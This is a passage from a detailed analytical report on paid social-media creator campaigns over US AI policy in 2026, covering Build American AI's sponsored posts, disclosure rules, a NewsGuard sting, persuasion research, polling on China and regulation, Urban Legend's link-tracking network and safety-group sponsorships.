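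Cooksey's worry about practicality deserves more weight than it usually gets. Adding a line of text is a small burden for a super PAC with lawyers, but a low threshold such as Texas's $100 will catch people who post as a hobby and have never heard of an ethics commission. Instead of a government mandate, Sorbo would prefer something like X's community notes, which let users add context to a post. That might work for a famous creator with many critics, but it would not have worked here because nobody outside the campaign knew who had paid Linke until WIRED reported it.

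### What sponsors ask for and what creators do

Build American AI's posts disclosed more about their sponsorship than some other political influencer campaigns did. In June 2026 the agency Activate HQ offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan with about 21,000 followers, paid work making videos on how rising costs were affecting people in the state. When she asked who was paying, she learned it was Majority Forward, a dark money group linked to the Senate Democrats' super PAC. The agency's conditions put Boyle off. Its emails, which the Times reviewed, said that "the paid partnership label will not be included in any posts" and that she would not mention the group.

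Majority Forward's arrangement closely resembles Build American AI's. Both groups could keep their donors secret, used an agency to find creators, and wanted posts about an issue. But Majority Forward offered its creators a deal with no label on their posts. It told the Times that the email simply explained the FEC's requirements and that it had followed them in full. It was probably right about the requirements, which are minimal.

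#### California

California has a disclosure law, and its governor's race shows how the law works in practice. Katie Porter's campaign paid 12 creators a total of $139,500, and the Times found three TikTok posts from them with no disclosure. In seven other cases, viewers could see the disclosure only by opening a section for comments TikTok considers potentially offensive. Avery Cyrus, who has 9.5 million TikTok followers, received $25,000 for what seems to have been one post, and deleted it after the Times asked about it. Porter said her campaign had reviewed every post and complied with the law. Jennings said he did not know why the disclosures were among the hidden comments. TikTok's software may have moved them there, in which case a real attempt to comply failed because of the filter.

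Tom Steyer's campaign paid at least 17 creators $5,000 or more. It also paid much smaller sums to people with few followers who posted often. *How paid influencers are flooding into the governor's race*, a news report on the California State Senate's website, describes Jaz Roche, who advertises her services from Pennsylvania. Accounts linked to her posted 34 times in ten days for Steyer or against his main Democratic rival, and on one of them she called herself a "so-cal girlypop". Paige Dunmeyer, who lives in Missouri, earned $1,320 from Steyer's race. She later talked about prices "here in Michigan" in videos for a Senate candidate. An ad label on those videos would have disclosed the payment but would not have corrected the impression that she was a local voter.

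Steyer defended the payments by saying that nobody in his operation had reviewed the posts in advance. The state's campaign finance watchdog investigated and closed the case without fines. The watchdog can currently ask a court to order a creator to disclose a payment, but this can take months, and the election may be over by then. Assemblymember Marc Berman therefore wrote a bill that would let the watchdog fine creators and committees up to $5,000 per violation without going to court.

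Reporters could trace Steyer's money through two firms and a talent agency to Greene because California, unlike the federal government, requires campaigns to report payments that pass through subcontractors. Such reporting requirements may be more useful than labeling rules for showing where the money went.

#### NewsGuard's test

Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how creators respond when a client asks them to conceal a payment. In October 2026, NewsGuard invented a consultancy, R&H Strategies, and emailed 60 American political creators. It offered each creator between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate whose politics matched the creator's own, and requested "that you not disclose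 that the video is paid content".

Twenty-one creators expressed interest without objecting to the condition. Five declined, and two asked about it. The other 32 presumably did not answer. NewsGuard then held 12 phone interviews, in which nine creators or their representatives confirmed that they would conceal the payment. Three of the nine were talent managers speaking for clients, and one manager later denied that the conversations amounted to an agreement. Nobody made a video or received any money.

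The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates the result by claiming that 35 percent of the creators "agree" to hidden payments. The 35 percent are the 21 who showed interest, and emailing to hear more is not the same as agreeing. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's more careful wording, that the 21 "were interested in the deal". NewsGuard got confirmation from nine of the 60 creators, or 15 percent. If the interested creators it did not interview would have answered like those it did, the true figure would be about a quarter.

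On the other hand, most of those who did not reply may never have read the email, so the share who showed interest should arguably be calculated from the 28 who answered rather than all 60. Three-quarters of those 28 showed interest. By either measure, the test suggests that a sponsor who wants secrecy can find willing creators without much trouble. Creators with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most receptive.

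Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator in Missouri, was one of the two who questioned the condition. Citing her state's disclosure rules, she asked the callers whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that". State rules of this kind do not cover races for Congress, so the clearest prohibition was TikTok's.

The test is weaker evidence about lifestyle creators, because NewsGuard chose people who already posted about politics and offered them a candidate they were likely to favour. A parent who posts about children's sport might be warier of politics or know less about the rules. Build American AI's reported price of $5,000 was at least two and a half times NewsGuard's, but no one has reported that Build American AI asked creators to hide the payment.

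#### What the public thinks

In a July 2026 survey of Americans by the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, 48 percent of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates, even if the payments were disclosed. Another 18 percent would allow it, and 17 percent would allow it for some kinds of content. About three-quarters were concerned about creators posting about politics while taking money from a campaign, a political committee or a platform.

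In *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) report these figures alongside *Paid to Post*, the Center for Democracy and Technology's map of the money and rules that connect sponsors, agencies, creators and platforms. They point out that secrecy also harms creators who take no money, because commenters now routinely accuse them of being paid for their opinions. Labels would protect those creators only if followers could trust that an unlabeled political post was unpaid, which they can't at present.

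The survey covered campaigns and candidates, so it does not show what people think of a nonprofit that pays a parent to praise an industry. They might object less, since no election is at stake. But if nearly half the public objects to payments that creators fully disclose, Build American AI had a practical reason to be content with a label that left out its name.

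## Whether such posts change opinions

No one appears to have published data on how many people saw Build American AI's posts or whether the posts changed anyone's mind, though the nonprofit and its agency, SM4, could have counted views and surveyed followers.

To measure the effect, an outsider would need a list of the posts, and reporters have identified only three from the first phase. The outsider would also need the number of people who watched each post, which can be far from the creator's follower count. Finally, the outsider would need to know what viewers and similar people who never saw the posts thought about AI, both before and after the posts appeared, and nobody can collect the earlier answers now. Comparing Megan Linke's followers with everyone else today would not isolate the effect, because people who follow an account about family life probably differed from the rest of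 the country before she posted anything.

SM4 could have avoided this fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which creators posted in early April and which posted a month later, then surveying both groups' followers in between.

The survey would have had to be large, though. Researchers usually express a shift in opinion in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations by the usual statistical standard, a simple comparison of two groups needs about this many people in each:

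n = 15.7 / d²

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. A shift a tenth of that size requires 157,000.

### Creators who seldom discuss politics

The closest study to the April posts is *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), by Chmel, Kim and colleagues. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Between August and December 2024 they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five new creators each. Some got creators who talked mostly about politics, from a progressive and often partisan standpoint. Others got creators who normally posted about subjects like food, fashion or celebrities but had joined a fellowship, the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten videos on public policy over a year. A placebo group got creators who hardly ever mentioned politics, and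 a control group got no recommendations.

The fellows closely resemble Linke, Melissa Strahle and Uche Madson. Most were women, most were in their thirties, and the median fellow had 347,000 followers. An outside organisation paid them to include a policy message in their otherwise ordinary feeds.

People don't watch many videos by strangers just because they are asked to, so the researchers paid some participants $20 for each fortnightly quiz they passed about their creators. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator, and the main results cover only them.

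Their views on policy moved to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with the placebo group. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. When researchers later asked participants to choose causes for donations, those who had followed either kind of progressive creator favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more. They did not become more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways.

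The fellows and the political creators had similar effects on policy views, although the fellows discussed politics far less. About 20 percent of the fellows' videos were political, versus 77 percent of the political creators' videos. At the viewing rates participants reported, someone following five fellows would have seen roughly 11 to 15 political videos, compared with 42 to 58 for someone following five political creators. Chmel and colleagues conclude that each political video probably had much more effect when it came from a creator who rarely made one. Participants also rated the fellows as more informative and trustworthy.

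That supports the idea of hiring family and lifestyle accounts. It is still an inference, because the researchers did not vary how many political videos a given creator made, and the two sets of creators differed in other ways. Part of the 0.1 gap also comes from the placebo group moving to the right during the campaign. Two of the five co-authors work for the organisation behind the fellowship, although only the academics could see the data.

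Build American AI's posts had much less opportunity to persuade. Each of the three named creators is known to have made one post, and the quoted message was a line or two long. If 13 political videos contributed equally to a total shift of 0.1, one video would produce a shift of about 0.008. Detecting that would take around 265,000 people in each group. The first video may well matter more than the thirteenth, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a single post would change most viewers' opinions very little.

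Linke's posts may have had somewhat larger effects than those in the experiment. Participants had known their creators for a few months at most, which is why the researchers think their estimates may be a lower bound. Many of Linke's followers had presumably known her for longer. The researchers also found signs of larger effects among people who initially disagreed with the creators' politics. If that holds for other subjects, left-leaning followers were a sensible audience for the AI industry, which already had a Republican president's support.

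Other studies are less encouraging for sponsors. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long experiment with college students by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, which found no change in attitudes. They also cite Kim and York, who found that loyal commenters disengaged from Instagram accounts that suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas war began. Linke's remark about building AI in the United States was probably too mild to drive followers away, but a warning that China wants their children's data might have done so.

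Long exposure to much stronger material can affect attitudes. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants. People whom researchers paid to unfollow hyperpartisan accounts on X felt 23.5 percent warmer toward the other party than a control group, and the change lasted at least six months. Those accounts routinely attack the other party, which is very different from publishing one cheerful post about staying organised.

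### How many people a few posts can move

According to 2024 Pew Research Center figures that Chmel and colleagues quote, 37 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 and 26 percent of those aged 30 to 49 regularly get news from creators. These figures are of limited use for estimating this campaign's audience. They leave out many of the people it was trying to reach, because someone who follows Madson for advice about motherhood may not think of her as a source of news, and they include many people who follow only political commentators.

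Strahle and Madson had about 1.8 million followers between them. Even if all of them were American adults who watched the post, they would make up less than 1 percent of the country's adults. Suppose the posts were as persuasive as the experiment's full four months of viewing, and raised support for a policy among those followers from 50 to 54 percent. National support would then rise by about three hundredths of a percentage point.

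A hundred creators with Madson's following would have about 41 million followers, ignoring overlap. Under the same very generous assumptions, they would shift national opinion by about 0.6 points. An ordinary national poll has a margin of error of around three points, so it could not reliably detect the effect of even this much larger campaign.

### Ad labels and named sponsors

All three creators labelled their posts as ads, and visible sponsorship seems to make a post less appealing. Smith found that sponsored Instagram posts drew about 30 percent fewer likes than unsponsored ones. More than a third of that gap appears to arise because creators put less effort into sponsored posts. When he compared identical posts, drawn from 9,697 pairs on Instagram and TikTok, the sponsored ones still drew 19 percent fewer likes.

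Smith identified sponsored posts by searching for terms such as "#ad", so the result concerns posts whose text disclosed the payment. It is a reasonable guide to the April posts but a poor one to unlabeled paid posts, which his method would have counted as unsponsored.

In earlier research that Smith reviews, Bairathi and Lambrecht used the Federal Trade Commission's warnings to creators about disclosure to isolate the effect of sponsorship, and also found that sponsorship reduced engagement. Smith also reviews a study by Giuffredi-Kähr and colleagues, which found that explicit disclosure affects how followers respond to sponsored content.

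However, likes are a poor measure of persuasion. A follower might like Linke's video for the children's sport and ignore the sentence about AI, or take in the sentence without liking the video. Fewer likes may also lead the platform to show the post to fewer people, in which case the label would reduce the sponsor's reach without making viewers any more sceptical.

These studies are mostly about products, and naming the sponsor could matter more for a political message. A viewer who learns that AI investors paid for a video about the importance of American AI has a reason to discount it that a viewer who sees only the word "ad" does not. But the name "Build American AI" reveals so little about the donors that showing it might not have reduced trust at all.

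Researchers could settle this with an experiment that shows randomly chosen people the same video with no label, the label "ad", the label "paid for by Build American AI", or the names of the group's known donors. They could then ask viewers what they think of the creator and of state AI laws. No published study appears to have done this with posts about AI.

### What the China argument does to opinion

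The second phase assumed that worry about China would make people more favourable to the American AI industry. There is little experimental support for this. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes a test in which researchers gave randomly chosen Americans different messages about an AI arms race. Only one message had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, while the others did little to change people's preferences.

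That test is old and used short written messages. The researchers suggested that videos might work better, and a video by a trusted creator is more powerful than a paragraph in a survey.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment with 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. These messages resemble the April posts, which presented AI as useful and pleasant, more than they resemble the script about China. The experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts.

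#### Testing the script's own argument

The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) comes close to testing the script. In mid-May, two weeks after WIRED's article, the center read 1,010 registered voters eight arguments for building data centers and asked after each whether it made them more or less likely to support construction. One argument was that without American data centers, "your family photos and passwords" would end up in Chinese ones that China's government could access. The script's line about "personal data from me and my kids" makes much the same appeal.

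The argument about family photos ranked last. The share of people it made more likely to support data centers exceeded the share it made less likely by 24 points. On the same measure, lower property taxes scored 36, blue-collar jobs 35, and the argument that China would win the "AI arms race" 30.

Two months later the Rainey Center asked 1,017 voters to choose between two arguments at a time. According to the centre's *Jobs Wins the Argument*, the jobs argument won 65 percent of its match-ups, the arms race argument 40 percent and the Chinese data storage argument 39 percent. The storage argument lost more often than it won in every subgroup, including Republicans.

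These results are evidence against the script, but they don't prove it would fail. People are poor judges of what would change their minds, and the centre didn't compare voters who had heard an argument with voters who hadn't. An argument that loses most of its contests can also still persuade some people. The centre doesn't name a funder for the polls. It favours data centers and describes opposition to them as resting on "misinformation". That makes the weak result for the China arguments more believable, since the centre would presumably have been glad to find them effective.

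The May poll also suggests that the script went wrong by trying to use voters' concern about their personal data to make them care about the AI race with China. When voters ranked seven priorities for data center policy, 21 percent put protecting Americans' personal data from foreign access first, nearly as many as chose the top priority, protecting local land and water. Only 10 percent put beating China in the AI race first, and 36 percent put it last.

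#### Choosing between China and something else

Several 2026 polls asked people to weigh competition with China against another goal. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, where he is head of product. It ran from 3 to 7 April, as the first creators were posting. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports a June survey by Noble Predictive Insights for The Center Square, a news service. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarises a September poll by Politico. The table shows these alongside the Rainey Center's question from May.

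| 2026 | Source | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Swartz | Stricter AI rules, against possibly giving up the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| May | Rainey Center | Local concerns about electricity and water, against making it easier to build data centers in the US | 48% local concerns, 28% easier building |
| June | Beecher Local | Strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, against national security and competing with China | 54% not worth the strain, 29% important for security and competition |
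| September | Goddard | Slowing down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, against potentially falling behind | Split |

The wording of the questions matters a good deal. A majority supported "stricter rules", which sounds moderate. People were divided over "slow down and potentially fall behind", which sounds like losing, even though 63 percent in the same poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The two questions about data centers set a local drawback, such as a higher electricity bill, against a distant contest. None of the four questions covered federal preemption, which the network wants.

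Support for competing with China is therefore real but tends to weaken when competing involves a trade-off. Republicans are the main exception. They split evenly, 39 to 39 percent, on the Rainey Center's question, and Politico found Trump voters especially keen to keep the American lead. The industry's message about China seems to suit conservative audiences best, but the brief that SM4 passed on was for left-leaning creators.

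A poll can also make either goal look popular by leaving out the trade-off. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a March poll in which both guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than beating China. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that want those protections, paid for the poll.

#### What Americans already believed

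RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, which RAND, a research organisation, funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Asked to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 72 percent gave it at least a 6. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43 percent called US leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The results are therefore closer than the headline figures of 72 and 43 percent suggest. Neither survey mentioned any drawback of leading.

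The first phase seems to have targeted groups that were among the least interested in American leadership. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of women considered it extremely or very important, compared with 50 percent of men. The figure was 34 percent among Democrats and 26 percent among adults under 30. A sponsor could see these people as the ones whose opinions could shift the most, or as the hardest to persuade.

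Many of them would not have found the script's news about China very surprising. In a Pew survey, 36 percent of Americans said China was more advanced in AI than the US, 12 percent said the US was ahead, and 33 percent weren't sure, though tests of the models show the US ahead. Distrust of Chinese companies was also widespread. In a May survey of 1,000 people by American Compass, a conservative think tank, 70 percent agreed that China's ruling party controls both its private companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other.

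Believing that China is ahead does not seem to turn people against regulation. Forty-three percent of Democrats thought so, compared with 30 percent of Republicans, and Democrats are also more likely to want AI regulated. Party loyalty may explain both views, but the pattern fits poorly with the theory behind the script.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications placed more importance on American leadership, but were no more worried about China taking the lead. This fits the first phase better. If familiarity with AI makes people value American leadership, posts that show a parent using AI would do more for Build American AI than posts that warn parents about China. It is equally possible that people who already like technology both use AI more and want their country to excel at it.

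### A bad year for the industry

Public opinion moved against the AI industry while the campaign was under way. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Only 12 percent wanted less, and even among Republicans 61 percent wanted more. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and just 8 percent too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

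A campaign that reached a small share of the population could have persuaded many of its viewers without noticeably affecting these figures. Nobody knows how its viewers' opinions would have changed without it. If concern about AI rose by six points nationally but by four among Madson's followers, the campaign could still have had an effect, even though a national poll would show concern rising.

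The posts and the polls are also about different things. Madson said it was important to invest in American AI, and a follower could agree and still tell a pollster that they wanted more regulation.

Opposition to data centers is the clearest sign of the change. Keith (2026), in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, describes Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, holding a rally in front of the site of an OpenAI and Oracle data center. In the Rainey Center's May survey, 48 percent of voters had an unfavourable view of data centers and 29 percent a favourable one. On its question about local concerns and domestic building, the lead for local concerns doubled from 10 points in February to 20 in May. The April posts appeared during that period, but these results are little evidence that they failed to persuade people, because the reported lines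 did not mention data centers, a subject Build American AI took up only at the end of August.

#### Where the super PACs spent their money

The industry's political committees became more cautious as the November election approached. Sledge analysed federal spending records for The Intercept and found that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate political money, told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

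Claypool may be right that public hostility made the super PACs' support a liability. However, the 5 percent figure combines Leading the Future's network with Public First, the rival network that favours tighter regulation, so it does not measure how the industry's message alone fared. Another explanation is that fewer people vote in primaries, so a million dollars buys more influence there, and supporting a likely winner in a safe seat is a reliable way to gain an ally in Congress. The article appeared on 29 October, which left a few days for late spending.

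Whatever the reason, a super PAC's choice of races reflects its managers' views about elections and is not evidence of what followers thought of an Instagram video. The nonprofit that paid the creators had begun its data center campaign only two months earlier, so it was not retreating.

#### The pledge to refuse the network's money

Opponents have tried to make accepting that money embarrassing for politicians. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to pledge to reject support from Leading the Future. QuitGPT, which began as a boycott of ChatGPT, says it has assembled more than 50 organisations, including the Sunrise Movement and Indivisible. Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, all Democrats, have signed the pledge.

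The pledge has limited practical effect because a candidate cannot stop a super PAC from running ads. A signatory can refuse to seek the help and publicly disown it, which could still matter to a network that wants allies in both parties. But politicians who already favoured stricter rules were unlikely to receive the money, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether the network is losing allies.

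As part of the pledge's case against Leading the Future, QuitGPT links to WIRED's article and accuses the network of paying TikTok creators to "stoke mass fear" of an AI arms race with China. The accusation goes beyond the evidence, since no published video using the script has come to light. It is still the creator campaign's most visible political consequence so far, and it came from a journalist's report of the offer rather than from anything a creator posted.

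## Other paid creator campaigns over AI policy

Build American AI is one of several groups that have paid, or appear to have paid, people to post about AI policy. The table compares the first phase of its campaign with campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate and with two earlier campaigns that were not about AI. Influenceable is a firm that pays conservative creators. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits that warn about the dangers of advanced AI.

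| Campaign | Payer | Go-between | Where | Label | Message | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle posts, April 2026 | Build American AI | SM4 | Instagram | "Ad", no sponsor named | America should lead in AI | Strong |
| At least two dozen AI campaigns, 2025–26 | Mostly unknown | Urban Legend | Mainly X | Mostly none | "Woke" AI, chip sales to China, less regulation | Strong on the agency, weak on its clients |
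| Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, January 2026 | Unknown | Possibly Influenceable | X | None reported | Congress would weaken Trump against China | Strong on shared wording, weak on payment |
| Posts against Florida's HB 1007, February 2026 | Unknown | Possibly Influenceable | X | None reported | The bill would cost jobs | Moderate on shared wording, weak on payment |
| Sponsored videos, 2025–26 | ControlAI | None reported | YouTube | Not reported | AI could escape human control | Strong, from the payer |
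| 30 media projects, 2025–26 | Future of Life Institute | None reported | Various | Not reported | AI safety | Strong, from the payer |
| Letters and columns against TikTok, 2022 | Facebook's parent, Meta | Targeted Victory | Local newspapers | None | TikTok endangers children | Strong, from internal emails |
| Chorus, 2025 | Sixteen Thirty Fund | Chorus | Various | Contract limited disclosure | Democratic politics | Strong, from contracts |

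### How links exposed Urban Legend's network

In November 2026 Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's unusually detailed investigation of Urban Legend, the firm that pays right-wing creators by results. Dowdell found that more than 80 creators on X had probably taken money, over more than a year, to recommend articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a critic of the AI industry, so it had a reason to look for misconduct. But it published its data, and the evidence is mainly links that other people can check.

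A firm that pays by results has to know which creator sent each reader, and the tracking gave the network away. A link in one of these posts usually worked like this:

1. The creator posted a short link made with Bitly, a common link-shortening service.
2. A reader who clicked on it went first to an address at mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the creator and the campaign.
3. That site forwarded the reader to the article almost instantly. In many cases the article's address then included a tag giving "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

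Dowdell searched for X posts whose links went through the same intermediate step and found more than 8,000. Each campaign promoted a different page, so he could count the campaigns by the pages their links led to. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen did.

Websites often track clicks, but here a middleman did the tracking instead of the destination site. Two clues point to Urban Legend as the middleman. First, WIRED reported in 2022 that Urban Legend used another domain, exc.to, and a creator who confirmed working for the firm had posted exc.to links that also passed through mycreator.studio. Second, whenever the tags on the final pages named a source, Urban Legend was among the names. Either clue might have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one that covers both.

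There is good evidence of how Urban Legend pays creators, but not of what anyone earned for a particular post. Under the firm's terms, found in an archived copy of its web app from December 2023, creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations, so a post that nobody clicked may have earned nothing. Kaya Jones, who shared over a hundred of the tracked links, some of them about AI, invited her followers to become paid influencers through a referral link to the firm.

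Some of the articles linked from unlabelled paid posts also look like advertising. Four of the five Trending Politics articles were in the site's "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus" categories. Lyceum started in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial it published in its first two months was the subject of an Urban Legend campaign. Upward News, which sells what it calls "native editorial advertisements", published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Urban Legend's first link to that article appeared within two and a half hours.

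This arrangement gives the client less control over a post than SM4's did. Build American AI supplied sample lines for creators to say. In an Urban Legend campaign, only the link's destination is fixed, and creators gain by writing whatever gets people to click, which may be cruder than anything a client would put in a brief.

### Who was behind the campaigns

The investigation has much weaker evidence about who hired Urban Legend. A tracking code identifies a creator and a campaign but not a client. The firm also has many clients, whose campaigns sometimes contradict one another. Its creators once included Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the FBI director, who both stopped posting its links in November 2024.

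The subjects of the AI campaigns suggest that they had several clients. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about China and chips. Most of the rest opposed regulation in other ways, and only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Some campaigns promoted Nvidia's letter on open-weight AI or an interview with Jensen Huang, then its chief executive. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks. A campaign's subject shows whose interests it served, which is a reason to suspect who the client was but does not prove it.

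Build American AI's connection to these campaigns is a single post, labeled as an ad, that mentioned the group directly. Model Republic says the network's campaigns "boosted" Nvidia and two AI industry dark money groups, so the post most likely promoted Build American AI or its message rather than chip sales. Given the label and the mention, the nonprofit probably paid for the post. It was also more open than the April posts, which were labeled as ads but did not name the group.

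There is no good reason to attribute the other campaigns to Build American AI. Its network depends heavily on the president of OpenAI, so it would be an odd client for articles calling OpenAI woke. Its director, Nathan Leamer, has also publicly supported closing loopholes in the controls on chip exports, which is hard to reconcile with paying people to praise chip sales to China. None of the evidence connects Urban Legend to SM4, whose reported right-wing partner remains unidentified.

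In a later article, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, Udinmwen (2026) presents all of the more than 80 creators, with 14 million followers, as paid to promote Nvidia's sales to China. The count of more than 80 covers creators across all the AI campaigns, only some of which concerned chip sales.

### Near-identical posts about two bills

Model Republic had investigated conservative creators twice before, with less evidence. The first investigation concerned the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to hostile countries, much as it reviews arms sales. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025, and it attracted little notice. On 15 January 2026, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of H200 chips to China, a dozen conservative accounts began attacking the bill. They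 had about 9.2 million followers in total, without adjusting for overlap.

Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* lists the similarities. Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the "AI race", seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and three warned about Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two also made the same rare mistake of typing "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, which is hard to do except by copying.

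Several posts were also wrong about the bill. One said that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it, although all its sponsors were Republicans. Laura Loomer, who had 1.8 million followers, warned that Jeffries could use it to approve chip sales to China, but the bill gives Congress a way to block sales. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to one of the misleading posts.

Nearly all of the posts stated or implied that America must beat China, the same appeal as in Build American AI's script. But this campaign used the slogan to protect the sale of American chips to China.

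The evidence that the accounts were paid is circumstantial. In 2025, Influenceable reportedly paid conservatives $1,000 or more per post to criticise a plan to stop food aid recipients from buying soda, and supplied the talking points. Six of the twelve accounts had apparent links to Influenceable's earlier campaigns. Johnston reports in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that one of the six, Gentry Gevers, had worked as a recruiter for the firm.

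Some of these links are weak. One is based on praise for *Sound of Freedom*, a hit film that Influenceable promoted in 2023 and that many conservatives recommended without being paid. Two of the accounts had labelled their posts about another film as paid partnerships, so they knew how to disclose a payment. Their January posts had no such label, which could mean that nobody paid them, or that they disclose payments for films but not for politics.

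Model Republic said that it did not know whether Influenceable had organised the posts, and that allies might have passed talking points around. It named Nvidia as the most obvious beneficiary, because Huang had publicly opposed the bill, but found no evidence that Nvidia had paid. Neither company responded before publication. The shared typo is good evidence that two people copied from the same text, but it doesn't show whether either of them was paid.

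The evidence in the second case is weaker. Starting on 22 February, five conservative accounts published seven posts in about 27 hours against Florida's House Bill 1007, which would regulate large data centers. The last post went up the night before a committee hearing. All seven posts warned of higher costs and urged people to stop the bill, and six said it would harm Trump's agenda. Johnston links four of the five accounts to Influenceable, again mostly through *Sound of Freedom*, but concedes that he has no "smoking gun".

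Short posts against a bill tend to resemble each other, since most say that it costs too much and that legislators should reject it. Two of the first ones open with "Absolutely spot on" and "Dead right", so they may be replies repeating the points of someone else's post. The resemblance is harder to explain in three of the Monday posts, which came from three accounts but all addressed the speaker of the Florida House by name, tagged the White House and used nearly the same phrases about jobs and energy bills. They seem to follow a common script, though volunteers can also share a script. The committee passed the bill 24 to 1, so the posts do not seem to have deterred many legislators.

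### Public First Action and the "doomer" charge

Leading the Future says the misinformation comes from its opponents, whom it calls "dark money doomer groups".

The part about money fairly describes Public First Action, the main group campaigning for stricter AI rules. Like Build American AI, it is a 501(c)(4) and does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported its total at the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, a gift it announced in February, so other donors had given at least $60 million. The public record does not account for most of that $60 million. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July.

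Public First Action may spend both of Anthropic's donations on public education and policy work but not on influencing the election of any candidate. Anthropic did not mention this condition in February, when many news outlets, including Transformer, assumed that the money would pay for election ads. The condition became public in April, when Transformer asked, for its article *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the silence had probably helped Public First Action look stronger than it was. Anthropic stated the condition openly in July.

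It also suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money, but this turned out to be wrong. According to Koltai, Public First Action had given its three allied super PACs a total of $24.3 million by the start of November, compared with the $40 million Leading the Future gave its two main ones.

The condition also restricts less than it appears to. If Anthropic pays for the educational work, Public First Action can save more of its other donors' money for elections. Educational ads can also come very close to electioneering. One Public First Action ad told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Build American AI can run similar ads under the same rules. Leading the Future's complaint about dark money therefore applies equally to Build American AI, its own nonprofit, except that Public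 First Action's largest known donor has identified itself.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome too. Its rivals say that the regulation it supports would hurt competitors more than Anthropic. It is also as willing as they are to invoke China. In its February announcement it called for keeping "America ahead in the AI race", and in July it asked for tighter controls on chip exports, a position at odds with the posts against the OVERWATCH Act.

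### What AI safety groups pay creators to do

No published evidence shows Public First Action paying creators. Other groups that warn about AI do pay them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint from The Washington Post, describes several arrangements. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million. By comparison, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views combined.

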